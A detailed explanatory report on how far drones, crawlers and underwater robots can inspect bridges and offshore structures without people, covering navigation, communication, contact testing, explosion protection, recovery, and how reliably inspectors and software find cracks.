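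In July 2019 the team took a drone to a bridge in Pittsburgh but could not get its autonomous systems working together in time, so a pilot flew it by hand near the beams to collect data. Six days later they tried again on the university's football field, with two cardboard boxes standing in for the bridge. The drone hovered in front of the chosen spot for 30 seconds. In the next test, when the user told it to approach, it moved backwards, probably because of an arithmetic error in its target position. The project ended without an autonomous contact measurement. Scherer left open whether a drone could control its contact force precisely enough, and whether one person could manage the workload.

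By 2026 a drone could take contact measurements by itself, at least indoors and on steel. *Autonomous Aerial Non-Destructive Testing* (Veenstra, Bazzana and colleagues, 2026) presents new control software for the Elios 3, a caged commercial drone designed for a human pilot. The drone stops half a metre from the surface, then moves forward slowly until it detects contact. It presses with about 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a 200-gram object, releases a gel that carries sound into the metal, and measures the metal's thickness with ultrasound. Magnets hold the probe in place, so the drone has to twist sideways as it backs away. The drone has no force sensor, so the software estimates the force by comparing the propellers' thrust with the drone's actual acceleration.

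In three flights in a cluttered test hall, the drone measured the wall of an air duct as 3 mm thick, to within 0.04 mm. By its own position estimate, it made contact within about 6 cm of its target. A moderately experienced pilot who flew the same measurement by hand kept losing a stable signal. That was one flight by one pilot, but Veenstra and colleagues explain convincingly that the pilot can judge the contact force only indirectly, for example from the sound of the propellers. If so, a person would be a poor backup for the moment of contact, though still useful for choosing where to measure.

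The test left out much of a bridge inspection. The drone started one to two metres from the duct and received the exact point to measure. The team has not yet tested it on non-magnetic materials such as concrete.

Chen and colleagues attach their robot to the bridge so that it doesn't have to push against it in mid-air. Wind should also affect the robot much less once it is attached. One version holds on to a steel girder with magnets and releases a small crawler. On a cable-stayed bridge in Missouri, the crawler drove up the side of a girder, applied gel, lowered an ultrasonic sensor and measured the steel at two points. It also let its operator see rust that was out of direct view. Another version clamps on to concrete girders, but someone has to adjust the clamp by hand to fit. In the tests, this version carried cameras rather than tools for testing concrete.

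Drones are also starting to do tapping tests. *Integrating acoustic tapping with a UAV platform for tile condition classification* (2026) uses sound to judge the condition of tiles, and it cites a 2017 hammering device for drones that inspect bridges.

### The inspector and the assistant drone

*A Virtual Reality-based Training and Assessment System for Bridge Inspectors* (Li, Karim and Qin, 2021) argues that even when software can fly the drone, the inspector should work with it as an assistant and take control in certain situations. An inspector who notices serious damage could pause the automatic flight, examine the spot and then let the flight resume. The inspector might also have to take over in an alarming situation, or when the inspector or an AI model anticipates a sudden need.

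The case for pausing is strong, because the best time to take another picture of a suspicious mark is while the drone is still beside it. But the inspector may not have to steer. Clicking on the mark, as in Scherer's design, would be enough if the drone could position itself and take the picture.

Li and colleagues expected inspectors to need flying skills, so they built a virtual-reality trainer. Trainees inspect the side of a bridge, its underside, a narrow space inside it and a pier, while dealing with wind, traffic and poor light. The system gives them separate scores out of 100 for keeping to the recommended path and speed, finishing on time, avoiding crashes, and spotting defects.

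Twenty-two people who had never flown a drone tried the exercise and crashed 203 times in their first session, about nine times each, counting any contact with the bridge, ground, water or traffic. The bridge's underside caused 63 of the crashes and the pier only 15. Average scores were lowest for safety (69) and highest for finishing on time (92). Eight trainees repeated the exercise twice. Their safety scores improved significantly in the second session and stayed up in the third.

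One trainee crashed 24 times and still strongly agreed that the tasks had gone well, which suggests that confidence is a poor basis for deciding who should take the controls.

The trainees flew by hand throughout, so the study did not measure how well people take over from an automatic flight. The crashes are still a reason to limit takeovers, because an inspector is likely to want a closer look in dark or cramped places, where a novice's flying is risky. It would be safer to let the inspector direct the drone while its obstacle avoidance stays on.

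### What transport departments report

Some inspectors already leave obstacle avoidance to the drone. Informed Infrastructure's *Off Rope! Drones for Bridge Inspection Increase Safety, Decrease Costs* describes how the engineering firm Stantec inspected a bridge 270 metres above the Colorado River. Its inspector Michael Marshall used a Skydio drone that avoids obstacles automatically. In Skydio's *Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles Transform Bridge Inspections*, Marshall recalls that with earlier drones the crew concentrated more on not hitting the bridge than on gathering data. He told Informed Infrastructure that with the newer drone he can be "the inspector on the screen."

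After the flight, engineers decide whether to send the drone back for another look or send people down on ropes. The inspection took about half as long as before, and Nevada's transport department put the savings at $40,000, according to the article. Marshall still considers it critical to have an engineer on site who can touch the defects.

Drones are now common in bridge inspection. The US Federal Highway Administration's factsheet *UAS 2.0* reports that they are in use in all 50 states and lists remote docking among the next improvements.

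The most impressive savings figures come from Skydio, which sells the drones. Skydio claims in *Caltrans saved $100K on a single bridge inspection* (2026) that one 20-minute flight at California's Coronado Bridge replaced a week of manual inspection. But the flight only collects pictures. Somebody still has to examine them, and pictures cannot replace any tapping or measuring that the manual inspection included.

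Public agencies have been more cautious. U.S. DOT's *Combining Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) with Advanced Digital Workflows* (2026) projects from a prototype that statewide use in New York would cut hours of hazardous work by 60%. In July, Caltrans' *Traffic Disruption-Free Bridge Inspection Initiative with Robotic Systems* (2026) said that what the department had learned from Chen and colleagues' study "could help" make inspections safer and more efficient, but it gave no savings figure. Chen and colleagues had not visited the bridges they selected in California because of flight restrictions and coordination problems.

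Federal law also limits staff savings by requiring an inspection team leader on site, as Rutgers CAIT's *Reaching New Heights* explains. Automatic flight can even increase the number of people who fly drones. According to Skydio's *60% faster inspections, $800K+ cost avoidance at ODOT*, Ohio's transport department began with a handful of bridge inspectors piloting drones and now has more than 40 trained operators, who also use the drones to monitor construction.

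## What technical obstacles still call for a person?

Some people watch inspection robots because a contract or a law requires it, and others because the robot might otherwise get lost, lose contact, hit something or get stuck. These technical obstacles mostly involve the robot's movement, and engineers have overcome some far more fully than others.

### Positioning without satellites

Satellite positioning often fails under a bridge and does not work under water. The robot then has to track its position by adding up its own movements, which engineers call dead reckoning.

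Small errors grow quickly this way. A motion sensor measures acceleration and rotation, and software adds up the acceleration over time to get speed, then adds up the speed to get position. A constant acceleration error *b* therefore produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the position estimate is 18 metres off after one minute. An error of less than a tenth of a degree in the drone's tilt has the same effect, because the software then counts part of gravity as acceleration.

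A camera slows the growth of error in the drone's estimated position. Software picks out distinctive points in the picture, such as corners and stains, and uses their apparent motion to correct the estimate. But Quach, Vo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cross-Session 3D LiDAR and Camera Fusion for Robust Localization* that the underside of a bridge often has few such points or repeats the same pattern. A laser scanner works in the dark, but a long flat surface gives nearly the same scan from one metre to the next, so the scans don't show how far the drone has moved along it.

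D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Not Losing Your Way*, tested a drone in an extreme case, an indoor corridor covered in white cloth. Over five flights, the typical position error was 1.52 metres. They then let the drone make its own landmarks. Its software measured how tightly the visible points fixed its position in each direction. When that measure fell too low, the drone dropped pebbles on the floor or dabbed the wall with a sponge. The typical error fell to 0.99 metres. An external tracking system kept the drone steady throughout, so the test did not show whether it could have flown on its own position estimate.

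The team also simulated 900 flights, and in 34% of them the estimate went badly wrong (a typical error above 1.5 metres). The share was 76% for fast flights without marks and 4% for slow flights with both kinds of marks. Flying slowly is a simple remedy, but it uses up battery. Sponge marks may be less suitable when inspectors are looking for stains.

Owners inspect the same structures repeatedly, so a drone can use photographs from earlier visits to work out where it is. Quach and colleagues took 60 phone photographs of a building's surroundings, and their drone later matched its own pictures to them. This corrected the drift of its laser scanner, and its estimated path stayed close to the satellite track they used as a check. The light and surfaces under a bridge would make matching harder than it was at this ordinary building.

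Longer flights are harder. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes a German contest in which drones had to fly a 9 km course without satellite positioning. Only three of the nine teams managed more than 100 metres of autonomous flight. The winning drone, built by Werner's team, corrected its position estimate by comparing the trees and buildings around it with a public height map. Its typical error was at most 11 metres on each contest flight, which is accurate enough to find a bridge but not a particular bolt. Without the correction, the typical error was as high as 53 metres, although on two of the six flights the correction made the estimate slightly worse.

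Underwater vehicles can also lose track of their position, and for longer. According to *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization* (Zhou, Gezer and colleagues, 2026), simple dead reckoning can drift by several kilometres an hour. Most modern autonomous underwater vehicles therefore carry a Doppler velocity log, which measures speed by bouncing sound off the seabed and can cut the drift to about 5% or less. The log works only while the seabed is in range. Otherwise, a mathematical model of the vehicle's motion can hold the drift to roughly 75 to 100 metres an hour.

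Acoustic beacons stop the error from growing by giving the vehicle a position fix that doesn't depend on its earlier movements. *AI-Aided Advancements in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Navigation* (2026) explains that this fix comes from timing sound signals. At Günzel and colleagues' Norwegian site, fixes arrived about every 1.7 seconds and scattered by only 9 cm.

The team's ROV relied on printed markers for the last few metres to the docking station, and small changes greatly affected how reliably it docked. The team first reused a route that had worked in shallow water. At a depth of 90 metres, the ROV docked in nine of ten attempts from the front, seven of ten from the left and six of ten from the right. When the team moved the route further from the station so that the camera could see more marker, the ROV docked in ten of ten attempts from the left and nine of ten from the right. Fish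 blocked the camera's view in the one remaining failure. Nearby steel also made the compass useless.

People still survey the structure, place the markers or beacons, and adjust the route when it fails. After that, the robot seldom needs someone to steer it just because it can't use satellite positioning.

### Radio, sound and weak links

Above water, a good private network is fast enough for remote control. In the tests for *Communication Architecture for Autonomous Power-to-X Platforms*, a private 5G network typically delivered a photograph in 70 milliseconds and steering commands in about 100 milliseconds. A robot walking at 1 m/s covers 10 cm in 100 milliseconds. However, the tests were on land, and a platform far from shore would also need a microwave or satellite link, which adds delay.

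Steel and thick walls disrupt radio links more than distance does. In *Lessons from the Field*, Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) describe steering a robot through a burned chemical plant in Germany from more than 200 metres away, for which they needed two radio repeaters on nearby roofs. Steel-reinforced brick walls weakened the signal so much that the fire brigade called off an indoor drone flight meant to give the operators a second view. *ASAP-MO* (2025) describes other field trials in which images and 3D scans got through only when nothing stood between the robot and its base, while short messages such as speed commands got through more reliably.

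Radio is almost useless under water. Seawater absorbs Wi-Fi signals within a few centimetres, according to *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025). Light carries a lot of data over short distances. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) reports that sound reaches up to 20 km. However, sound carries little data and is vulnerable to noise. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives typical acoustic data rates by distance.

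The table shows how long each link would take to send the same 223-kilobyte photograph. Only the 5G time was measured. The others are calculated from the data rates and don't include retransmissions, so real times would be longer.

| Link | Data rate | Time for one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Data cable to the dock (Günzel and colleagues) | Up to 500 Mbit/s | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Private 5G, on land | Not stated | 0.07 seconds |
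| Light under water, 20–30 m (Günzel and colleagues) | 4–10 Mbit/s | 0.2–0.4 seconds |
| Sound, up to 1 km | Up to 100 kbit/s | 18 seconds or more |
| Sound, 1–5 km | About 20 kbit/s | 1.5 minutes |
| Sound, low-cost fleet | 30 bytes every 4 seconds | About 8 hours |

Sound also causes a delay, because it travels only about 1.5 km per second in water. A status report from 3 km away is two seconds old when the operator reads it, and an order to stop takes another two seconds to reach the vehicle. A vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s would cover 6 metres in those four seconds, so an operator cannot steer it around a pipe from that distance.

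When the communication link is weak, the vehicle must hold its course, avoid obstacles and abandon a failing mission by itself. The supervisor can still set goals and call a halt. In the low-cost fleet, the operator sees each vehicle's status and can order it to abort. But losing the link does not make the vehicle more capable, so an operator may have to accept autonomy they would not have chosen.

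At the burned plant, the weak link had the opposite effect and made the robot more dependent on its operators. Lichtenfeld and colleagues had a box of sensors and software that could have mapped the building and helped with driving, but it needed Wi-Fi to reach the operators and was not sealed against the corrosive air. They removed it and steered entirely by hand. Software can help when the link is weak only if it runs on the robot and doesn't need to send much data back.

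Robots can also extend their own radio coverage. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes robots that set down radio relays as they explore and, after a period out of contact, return to a place with a strong signal. This would be useful inside a large platform, but it does not remove the limits of communicating by sound in open water.

### Wind and wires near the structure

Air speeds up around the edges of a structure and forms eddies behind it, so the force on a drone can change within a metre. An ordinary flight controller corrects for a gust only after the gust has moved the drone. Half a metre of movement that would be harmless in open air can cause a collision beside a turbine blade.

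One remedy is to measure the wind before it reaches the drone. *Onboard Wind-Preview Model Predictive Control Using Pitot-Static Sensing for Multirotor UAVs* (2026) describes a drone that carries an airspeed probe on a boom. The researchers tested it in repeatable gusts of about 2 and 4 m/s from an industrial fan, and outdoors in a 4 m/s wind with gusts of up to 7.5 m/s. A longer boom gives earlier warning but makes the drone harder to fly. The team no longer considered flight safe with a 1.5-metre boom, and even that length would give less than 0.4 seconds' warning of a 4 m/s gust.

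Another approach lets the controller learn the disturbance during flight. In *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026), a tiny drone flew sideways through the disturbed air behind a building-like obstacle in a 2.5 m/s wind. Motion-capture cameras supplied its position, and a separate computer did the calculations.

These experiments are sensible, but a wind of 4 m/s is only a gentle breeze, so they provide little evidence about inspecting an offshore turbine on a rough day. For now the main protection is a wind limit, and a person usually sets it and decides whether to fly. Under water, a person has to make the same decision about currents. Günzel and colleagues measured flows of up to 0.8 m/s outside their docking station and used current data to choose when to run their tests.

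Wires and ropes are hard to detect because they cover only a few pixels in a camera image and reflect very little sound. *Saranga* (2026) tested a palm-sized drone that navigates by ultrasound among thin plastic and aluminium poles, and it succeeded in 17 of 21 trials. That is a good result for a sensor that uses milliwatts of power, but a drone that fails about one time in five is too unreliable to fly unattended among cables.

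Radar looks more promising. The drone in *Omnidirectional Solid-State mmWave Radar Perception for UAV Power Line Collision Avoidance* (2026) typically detected power lines from more than 10 metres away, early enough to avoid them while flying at about 10 m/s. It also avoided a steel wire 1.2 mm thick. In *Acetrans* (2025), a drone carrying a suspended load detected a 4 mm rope across its path and flew over it.

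A drone flying at 10 m/s that detects a wire 10 metres away has one second to react. A remote supervisor would spend much of that second noticing the wire, so the drone has to avoid it automatically. People are more useful before the flight, when they can check for temporary ropes and scaffolding and keep the route away from them. Before dropping that check, operators would want to know how often the drone's radar misses a wire over many hundreds of approaches, in rain and close to large steel surfaces.

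### Explosive gas

Fuel leaking on an oil or gas platform can explode if something ignites it, so an inspection robot must not produce a spark. Preventing this takes a lot of engineering. Offshore Engineer's *ANYbotics Unleashes Four-Legged AI Robot for Oil and Gas Inspections* (2026) lists the protective measures used in ANYbotics' walking robot, ANYmal X.

The robot's computer and inspection equipment sit in sealed, nitrogen-filled chambers that keep flammable gas away from the electronics. The battery and the twelve leg motors are in flameproof casings, which are strong enough to contain an internal explosion and keep the flame from reaching the gas outside. Walking can build up static electricity, which drains into the floor through conductive feet. The robot also monitors its temperature and shuts off parts that get too hot, since a hot surface can ignite gas without a spark. Energy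 barriers protect the charging and data connections.

ANYbotics designed the robot to meet ATEX and IECEx, the European and international standards for equipment in explosive atmospheres. The company's chief technology officer says the team went through the robot component by component with the certification bodies, asking what could "create an ignition source". Certification suits this obstacle because that question has a definite answer. Once the robot passes, nobody has to stand beside it to make sure it doesn't spark.

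Certification against ignition doesn't cover how the robot behaves, so a robot that meets both standards could still walk past a leak, read the wrong gauge or block an escape route. ANYbotics' software can pass its findings to a plant's maintenance system, where they can become work orders, but a person still has to decide which readings justify a work order.

Mitchell and colleagues warned in 2021 that people wrongly believed robots came certified as "safe" for their first use, and that no framework ensured their safety throughout their working lives. An explosion-protection certificate could easily encourage the same belief. At the burned plant in Germany, the damaged reactor held a gas so sensitive to shock that a dropped tool might have detonated it, even with protection against sparks.

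### Touching and repairing

Mistakes have worse consequences in contact work than in visual inspection, even when the movements are simple. A robot can retake a blurred photograph, but bending a valve stem or scraping off a protective coating damages the structure.

When a rigid arm presses on steel, a position error barely visible in a photograph can break a fitting because the contact is so stiff. The force is roughly the stiffness of the contact multiplied by the position error. With a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, for example, an error of 1 cm adds 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20 kg object.

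Engineers can measure and limit the force, or they can make the tool softer. Veenstra and colleagues' drone measured and limited the force while taking readings from the wall of an air duct. Partridge, in *How robotic subsea inspection is transforming offshore energy infrastructure management*, describes soft arms for delicate underwater work, including a robotic tentacle that bends to fit whatever it touches. But Partridge says steered ROVs remain "essential workhorses".

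Lichtenfeld and colleagues used a soft tool for a job where a mistake could have been catastrophic. After the fire, the plant's managers needed a valve opened to let in a gas that would make the reactor safe. Turning the valve might have set off an explosion, so everyone stayed about 200 metres away. The robot's arm was too short to reach the valve without a risk of tipping over, so the plant's locksmith shop made an extension, and the team put a loop of metal rope at the end. The loop could pull the lever round even if the arm was slightly out of place, which would have been harder with a rigid gripper.

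The team practised on a similar valve in another building, secured the tool so that it could not fall, and marked its tip with yellow tape because the light was poor. The drive to the valve took about ten minutes. A member of the plant's crisis team watched the video and confirmed the correct reactor and valve. The robot opened the valve, and a drone outside filmed a flowmeter to confirm that the gas was flowing.

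Software could have taken over some of this work. Lichtenfeld and colleagues say automatic driving between waypoints would have been particularly useful, since they knew where the reactor was. It's much harder to see how software would have detected that the arm was too short, devised a rope loop and arranged for a locksmith to make it. Measurement by touch is a much better candidate for automation than repair, because measuring thickness is the same task repeated many times, while repairs often involve one-off problems like this.

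### Getting a stranded robot back

A robot often gets stuck because a motor, a sensor, the battery or the radio has failed, and it may need that same part to free itself. A safe state such as hovering or landing helps only while the robot has power and a safe place to stop. A drone that makes an emergency landing at sea may be lost.

Günzel and colleagues lowered their ROV to the seabed with 20 metres of cable floating free for normal work and another 80 metres in reserve in case they had to retrieve it. They kept it switched on throughout the deployment because only a magnet held close to the ROV can turn it on. If it had shut down away from its dock, it might have drifted off with no way for anyone to restart it. In earlier tests nearer the surface, waves had been strong enough to knock it out of the dock.

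Robots can recover from some mishaps on their own. The robots in *An Addendum to NeBula* have software that detects a fall and tries to recover from it. But its developers warn that hidden software faults remain even after endless testing, and that unexpected combinations of hardware, software and surroundings can cause failures. During one of Werner and colleagues' contest flights, a faulty Wi-Fi card restarted the drone's main computer. On an airfield, someone can walk over and collect the drone afterwards.

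Offshore, the same fault could require a boat, a helicopter or a second underwater vehicle. Strandings may be rare. Mildon's robot needed no service visit during six months on a Shell platform, but that is only one robot. Even a successful mission can leave work for people. The corrosive air in the German plant damaged the robot's seals and tracks, and the team had to decontaminate the robot and replace parts.

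Recovering a robot also requires a different person from the one who supervises its mission. A supervisor on shore can restart a program or steer the robot around a misplaced toolbox but can't lift it if it falls between two pipes. An owner who removes the supervisor may therefore still need to pay for a crew that can reach the site.

### Situations outside the training data

Much of a robot's software now learns from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. It tends to work well on things that resemble those examples and less predictably on anything else.

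The contest drone's task, finding red flags on poles, was a favourable case because Werner and colleagues knew in advance exactly what the flags looked like. They trained the detector on simulated images in many kinds of weather, then on recordings of exact replicas of the flags. The detector found 11 of 13 flags over six flights. Developers of inspection robots will rarely know so precisely what their robots will encounter.

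A fire, collision or storm can leave equipment looking unlike anything in the training data. Lichtenfeld and colleagues photographed pliers, a fire extinguisher and a door that were severely damaged in an incident. They expect ordinary object detectors to do worse on such objects and are considering compiling a set of images to test this. This weakness matters because an owner may most want to send a robot instead of a person just after an accident.

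The change can be invisible. Zhou and colleagues trained small neural networks to estimate an AUV's speed from its motor commands and motion sensors, so it could navigate without a Doppler velocity log. Position errors were lower on average than with the log, but the size of the improvement depended on the ocean current, which was not among the networks' inputs. The researchers also advise replacing the log with a dummy of the same shape and weight if it is removed after training, because the vehicle would otherwise move differently through the water and the networks' training would no longer match it.

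Some newer robots plan with large language models, which can turn a request in ordinary words into a list of steps. A vision model labels what the camera shows, and the language model uses the labels to decide where to go. This helps with requests that no programmer foresaw, such as "find out what is dripping near the pumps". It also allows a new kind of mistake, in which the vision model mislabels a pump and the language model produces a reasonable plan for inspecting the wrong one. Obstacle avoidance will stop the robot from walking into that pump, but it won't reveal the mistake.

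These planners can also depend on the radio link. *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (2025) reports that robots whose language model runs on a server need continuous contact with it, and enough onboard software to get back into range when they lose contact. A robot deep inside a steel platform could lose contact with its planner and its supervisor at the same time.

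A person can catch the wrong-pump mistake by reading the plan before the robot sets off, as the crisis-team member did by checking the reactor on video. Reading the plan takes little time and doesn't require anyone to watch the whole mission. It seems a sensible minimum until an operator has measured how often a planner makes mistakes on their own site.

### How far each obstacle has yielded

The obstacles below are ranked from most to least fully overcome. The ranking is a judgement, because the tests differ too much to score on a common scale.

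| Rank | Obstacle | Progress so far | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignition of explosive gas | Solved well enough for commercial delivery | Judges what the robot finds |
| 2 | Positioning | Good with maps, markers or beacons; poor on bare, unfamiliar surfaces | Prepares the site and corrects routes |
| 3 | Wind and thin obstacles | Radar detects wires; wind tests remain mild | Sets wind limits and checks for ropes |
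| 4 | Communication | Good above water with a private network; very limited by sound | Sets goals and can abort |
| 5 | Contact and repair | Light, repeated measurements work; unusual repairs do not | Plans and steers the repair |
| 6 | Recovery | Robots recover from some falls and lost links | Travels to the robot |
| 7 | Unfamiliar situations | Works best on what resembles the training data | Checks plans and takes unusual cases |

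Communication is the hardest to rank. The limits on sending data by sound under water have barely changed and probably won't, but a vehicle that positions itself well and avoids obstacles needs to communicate less. Unfamiliar situations come last because nobody can list them in advance, whereas an owner can budget for a known need such as a recovery boat.

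## Can software be trusted to find the defects?

Software is useful for pointing out suspicious marks in inspection photographs, but recent tests do not show that it finds dangerous cracks reliably enough to review the photographs without a human. Human inspectors also miss many cracks, so software that is far from perfect could still improve an inspection.

### How well people find cracks

Engineers rate an inspection by its probability of detection, the chance that it finds a defect of a given size. To measure it, they give many inspectors the same parts with known cracks and count how many inspectors find each crack. The probability normally rises with crack length, which gives a curve. Engineers often summarise the curve by the crack lengths that inspectors find 50% and 90% of the time.

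They also count false alarms, which are reports of cracks that do not exist. An inspector who reports every scratch may miss fewer cracks but will send colleagues to re-examine a lot of sound steel.

In 2001 the US Federal Highway Administration published *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges*, the first complete study of the method since national inspection standards began in 1971. Forty-nine state inspectors worked through ten tasks on seven bridges. When they rated the condition of a deck or its supports, they gave the same part four or five different ratings between them, on average. Owners often order close-up inspections to find small defects, but only 3.9% of the close-up weld inspections correctly reported signs of cracking. Of the 22 teams that estimated how much of a concrete deck had come loose beneath the surface, only six came within five percentage points of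 the researchers' figure.

*Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) concentrated on cracks. At Purdue University in Indiana, the team hung short pieces of girder from a frame about 8 metres high to simulate a highway bridge. Inspectors worked from a lift, with wooden braces in their way. Thirty working inspectors each spent about four hours examining 147 painted specimens containing 70 cracks, which were 13 to 137 mm long. The first 11 inspectors also tried two other tests, which the team then dropped because the inspectors found so little.

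| Test | Inspectors | Average share of cracks found |
|---|---|---|
| From the ground | 11 | 4% |
| Close up, unpainted weathering steel | 11 | 11% |
| Close up, painted steel | 30 | 65% |
| Painted steel, cracks of 13–25 mm | 30 | 46% |
| Painted steel, cracks of 127–140 mm | 30 | 91% |

The first two results are probably too pessimistic. Some cracks were impossible to see from the ground, and rust had grown over the cracks in the weathering steel, whereas traffic on a real bridge would keep such cracks fresh. The fairest baseline is the painted steel, where inspectors had a 50% chance of finding a crack 25 mm long. The chance reached 90% only at 140 mm, slightly longer than any crack in the test.

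The best inspector found 60 of the 70 cracks and the worst found 22. Inspectors averaged 90 false alarms each, about two-thirds of the cracks they reported, although this count includes "possible" cracks that they marked for follow-up. Those who raised more false alarms did not find more cracks, which suggests that the inspectors differed in skill as well as in caution. Experience didn't help. Many inspectors said they had seen very few real fatigue cracks (cracks that grow under repeated loading) in their careers.

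These inspectors knew it was a test, and their instructions warned that any piece might contain cracks. On an ordinary working day, when most steel is sound, inspectors could easily do worse.

In a follow-up using the Purdue specimens, Dorafshan, Campbell and colleagues (2021) had four inspectors examine them with a drone, then gave the videos to 19 others to review at their desks (*Benchmarking Unmanned Aerial Systems-Assisted Inspection of Steel Bridges for Fatigue Cracks*). Crack detection was comparable to that of the 30 hands-on inspectors, but the hands-on inspections were more accurate overall. A drone can therefore collect useful evidence of cracks, at least on a test frame, but Campbell's *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members* reports that inspectors reading the video still varied widely.

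Campbell also had five inspectors measure a badly corroded steel member and four engineers calculate how much load it could carry. The inspectors recorded thickness differently, and the engineers interpreted the inspection reports differently. Better software for reading photographs would do little to reduce the differences among the engineers, which arise at the decision stage.

### The crack at Memphis

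On 11 May 2021, inspectors examining the cables of the Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis, Tennessee, noticed a fracture in a steel girder, a hollow box that holds the ends of an arch together. If the girder had failed completely, the span could have collapsed. The bridge closed that day and did not fully reopen until August.

*I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues, 2021) traced the fracture to two weld repairs made during the girder's manufacture, before the bridge opened in about 1973. Hydrogen in the hot metal had caused two cracks, 17 and 20 cm long, on the inside of the box girder. They stayed the same size for years, then spread through the steel in three sudden stages, probably because of cold weather combined with heavy traffic. In the second stage, the cracking reached the outside of the girder, where people could see it.

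| When | Who looked, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | The manufacturer's checks after the repairs | Missed both cracks |
| 1982 | Ultrasonic test of the weld | Recorded a tiny flaw; missed both large cracks |
| 2016–2020 | Arkansas's yearly inspections | Nobody reported the fracture |
| May 2019 | Drone, filming for an inspection of the cables | Recorded the fracture; nobody reported it |
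| May 2021 | Engineer inspecting the cables | Noticed the fracture by chance |

The tiny flaw from 1982 was a 4 mm crack, which the testers recorded as slag, a residue of welding. The same method missed two cracks more than 40 times as long in the same weld.

A kayaker's photograph from 2016 appears to show the fracture from a distance, which would mean it was visible for about five years. The drone footage is clearer evidence that it was there by May 2019. The Arkansas transport department (ARDOT, 2021) explained that a contractor shot the video while inspecting the cables and the upper part of the bridge. The video also showed the steel below, but the inspection didn't cover it.

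The drone flew close enough for its camera to record the damage, but nobody noticed the crack in the footage at the time. Software that searched every frame for cracks, whatever the purpose of the flight, might have caught it two years earlier. This is a good reason to run such software on footage that owners already have, though nobody has shown that it would have detected this fracture.

The yearly inspections failed for a different reason. Arkansas Online quotes the department's internal investigation, which found that the same person inspected the arch spans in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020, although records showed that the lead inspector changed. Another inspector did the 2018 inspection but had never inspected the affected part of the bridge. Colleagues had raised concerns about the first inspector, but managers had not acted on them adequately.

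The department dismissed the inspector, who said unsafe access equipment had prevented a proper look at the girder. The department rejected that explanation, according to ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*. Whichever account is right, an inspector who missed the fracture one year was likely to miss it the next year for the same reason. The department has since barred anyone from inspecting its largest bridges twice in a row.

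### What tests of software measure

Defect-recognition software usually learns from photographs in which people have marked the damage. Developers then test it on other photographs, and the software's scores are hard to compare with the Purdue results.

*FORTRESS* (2025), for example, presents a program that outlines damage pixel by pixel. Its developers tested it on several collections of images that differed significantly from its training data. It achieved F1 scores of 0.74 on bridges, 0.73 in tunnels and 0.75 on building facades. An F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of the program's marks that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the real damage that it marks:

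F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect program has an F1 score of 1. A score of 0.74 could mean that the program marks 74% of the damage (recall) and that 74% of its marks are correct (precision). It could also mean 97% recall with 60% precision, or 60% recall with 97% precision. An owner who fears a collapse would much prefer 97% recall, but the F1 score is the same in all three cases.

Scoring a program by the share of damaged pixels it marks can also hide missed cracks. Suppose a photograph shows one large patch of crumbling concrete, covering 9,100 pixels, and nine fine cracks of 100 pixels each. A program that outlines the patch perfectly and misses every crack has marked 91% of the damaged pixels but found only one of the ten defects.

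The scores are still encouraging, because the program performed about equally well on three kinds of structure. But if the developers retrained it on part of each new collection, it may do worse on a bridge it has never seen. Photographs of one bridge share the same paint, stains and light, so training on some of them helps the program with the rest.

Other developers report accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. *Saliency-Guided Deep Learning for Bridge Defect Detection in Drone Imagery* (2025) cites an earlier method that reached 80% on CODEBRIM, a standard collection of photographs of concrete bridge defects. Accuracy is informative when damaged and sound surfaces are about equally common in the test, but on a real structure nearly all surfaces are sound.

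Suppose a drone brings back 10,000 photographs, of which 20 show a crack. A program that labeled every photograph clean would be 99.8% accurate but would miss every crack. A much better program might detect 90% of the cracks and raise a false alarm on 5% of the clean photographs. It would flag 18 photographs with cracks and 499 without, so a person checking its alerts would find a real crack in about one of every 29 flagged photographs.

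All these scores leave out defects that the camera never recorded clearly. The whole inspection's chance of detecting a crack is the chance that a photograph shows it clearly enough, multiplied by the chance that the reader then recognises it. If the photographs show 70% of the cracks and the software recognises 80% of those, the inspection finds 56%, and better software could raise that to 70% at most.

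An inspector also has to go through dozens of images of a whole bridge, combine different views of the same part, cite the images that support each judgement, and apply the official rating standards. *BridgeEQA* (2025) notes that existing methods can classify defects, answer questions about images, and write reports, but its developers knew of no method that evaluated the full chain of reasoning in a real inspection. AI has improved quickly since then, and newer models may read photographs much better, but an owner would still need a test of that whole chain to know whether they can carry it out.

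Results from bridges may not hold for turbine blades or subsea steel. Blades are made of layered composites that can be damaged beneath an intact surface, while marine growth and murky water can hide a crack from an underwater camera. The offshore trials described earlier provide little evidence of whether software can find such defects, because they mostly tested whether robots could reach and record the equipment.

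### Four passes over the same crack

A robot that inspects every day may find a crack it missed the day before, depending on why it missed the crack.

Suppose one pass finds a crack half the time. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it four times in a row is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so four passes find it about 94% of the time. But if the cause of the miss is present on every pass, such as a bracket blocking the camera's view, four passes still find the crack only half the time.

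Real inspections probably fall somewhere in between. The middle column below assumes that the method always misses a quarter of the cracks and finds each of the others two times in three. A single pass therefore also finds 50% of the cracks on average.

| Passes | Independent misses | Some cracks never detectable | Same cause every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
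| 4 | 94% | 74% | 50% |
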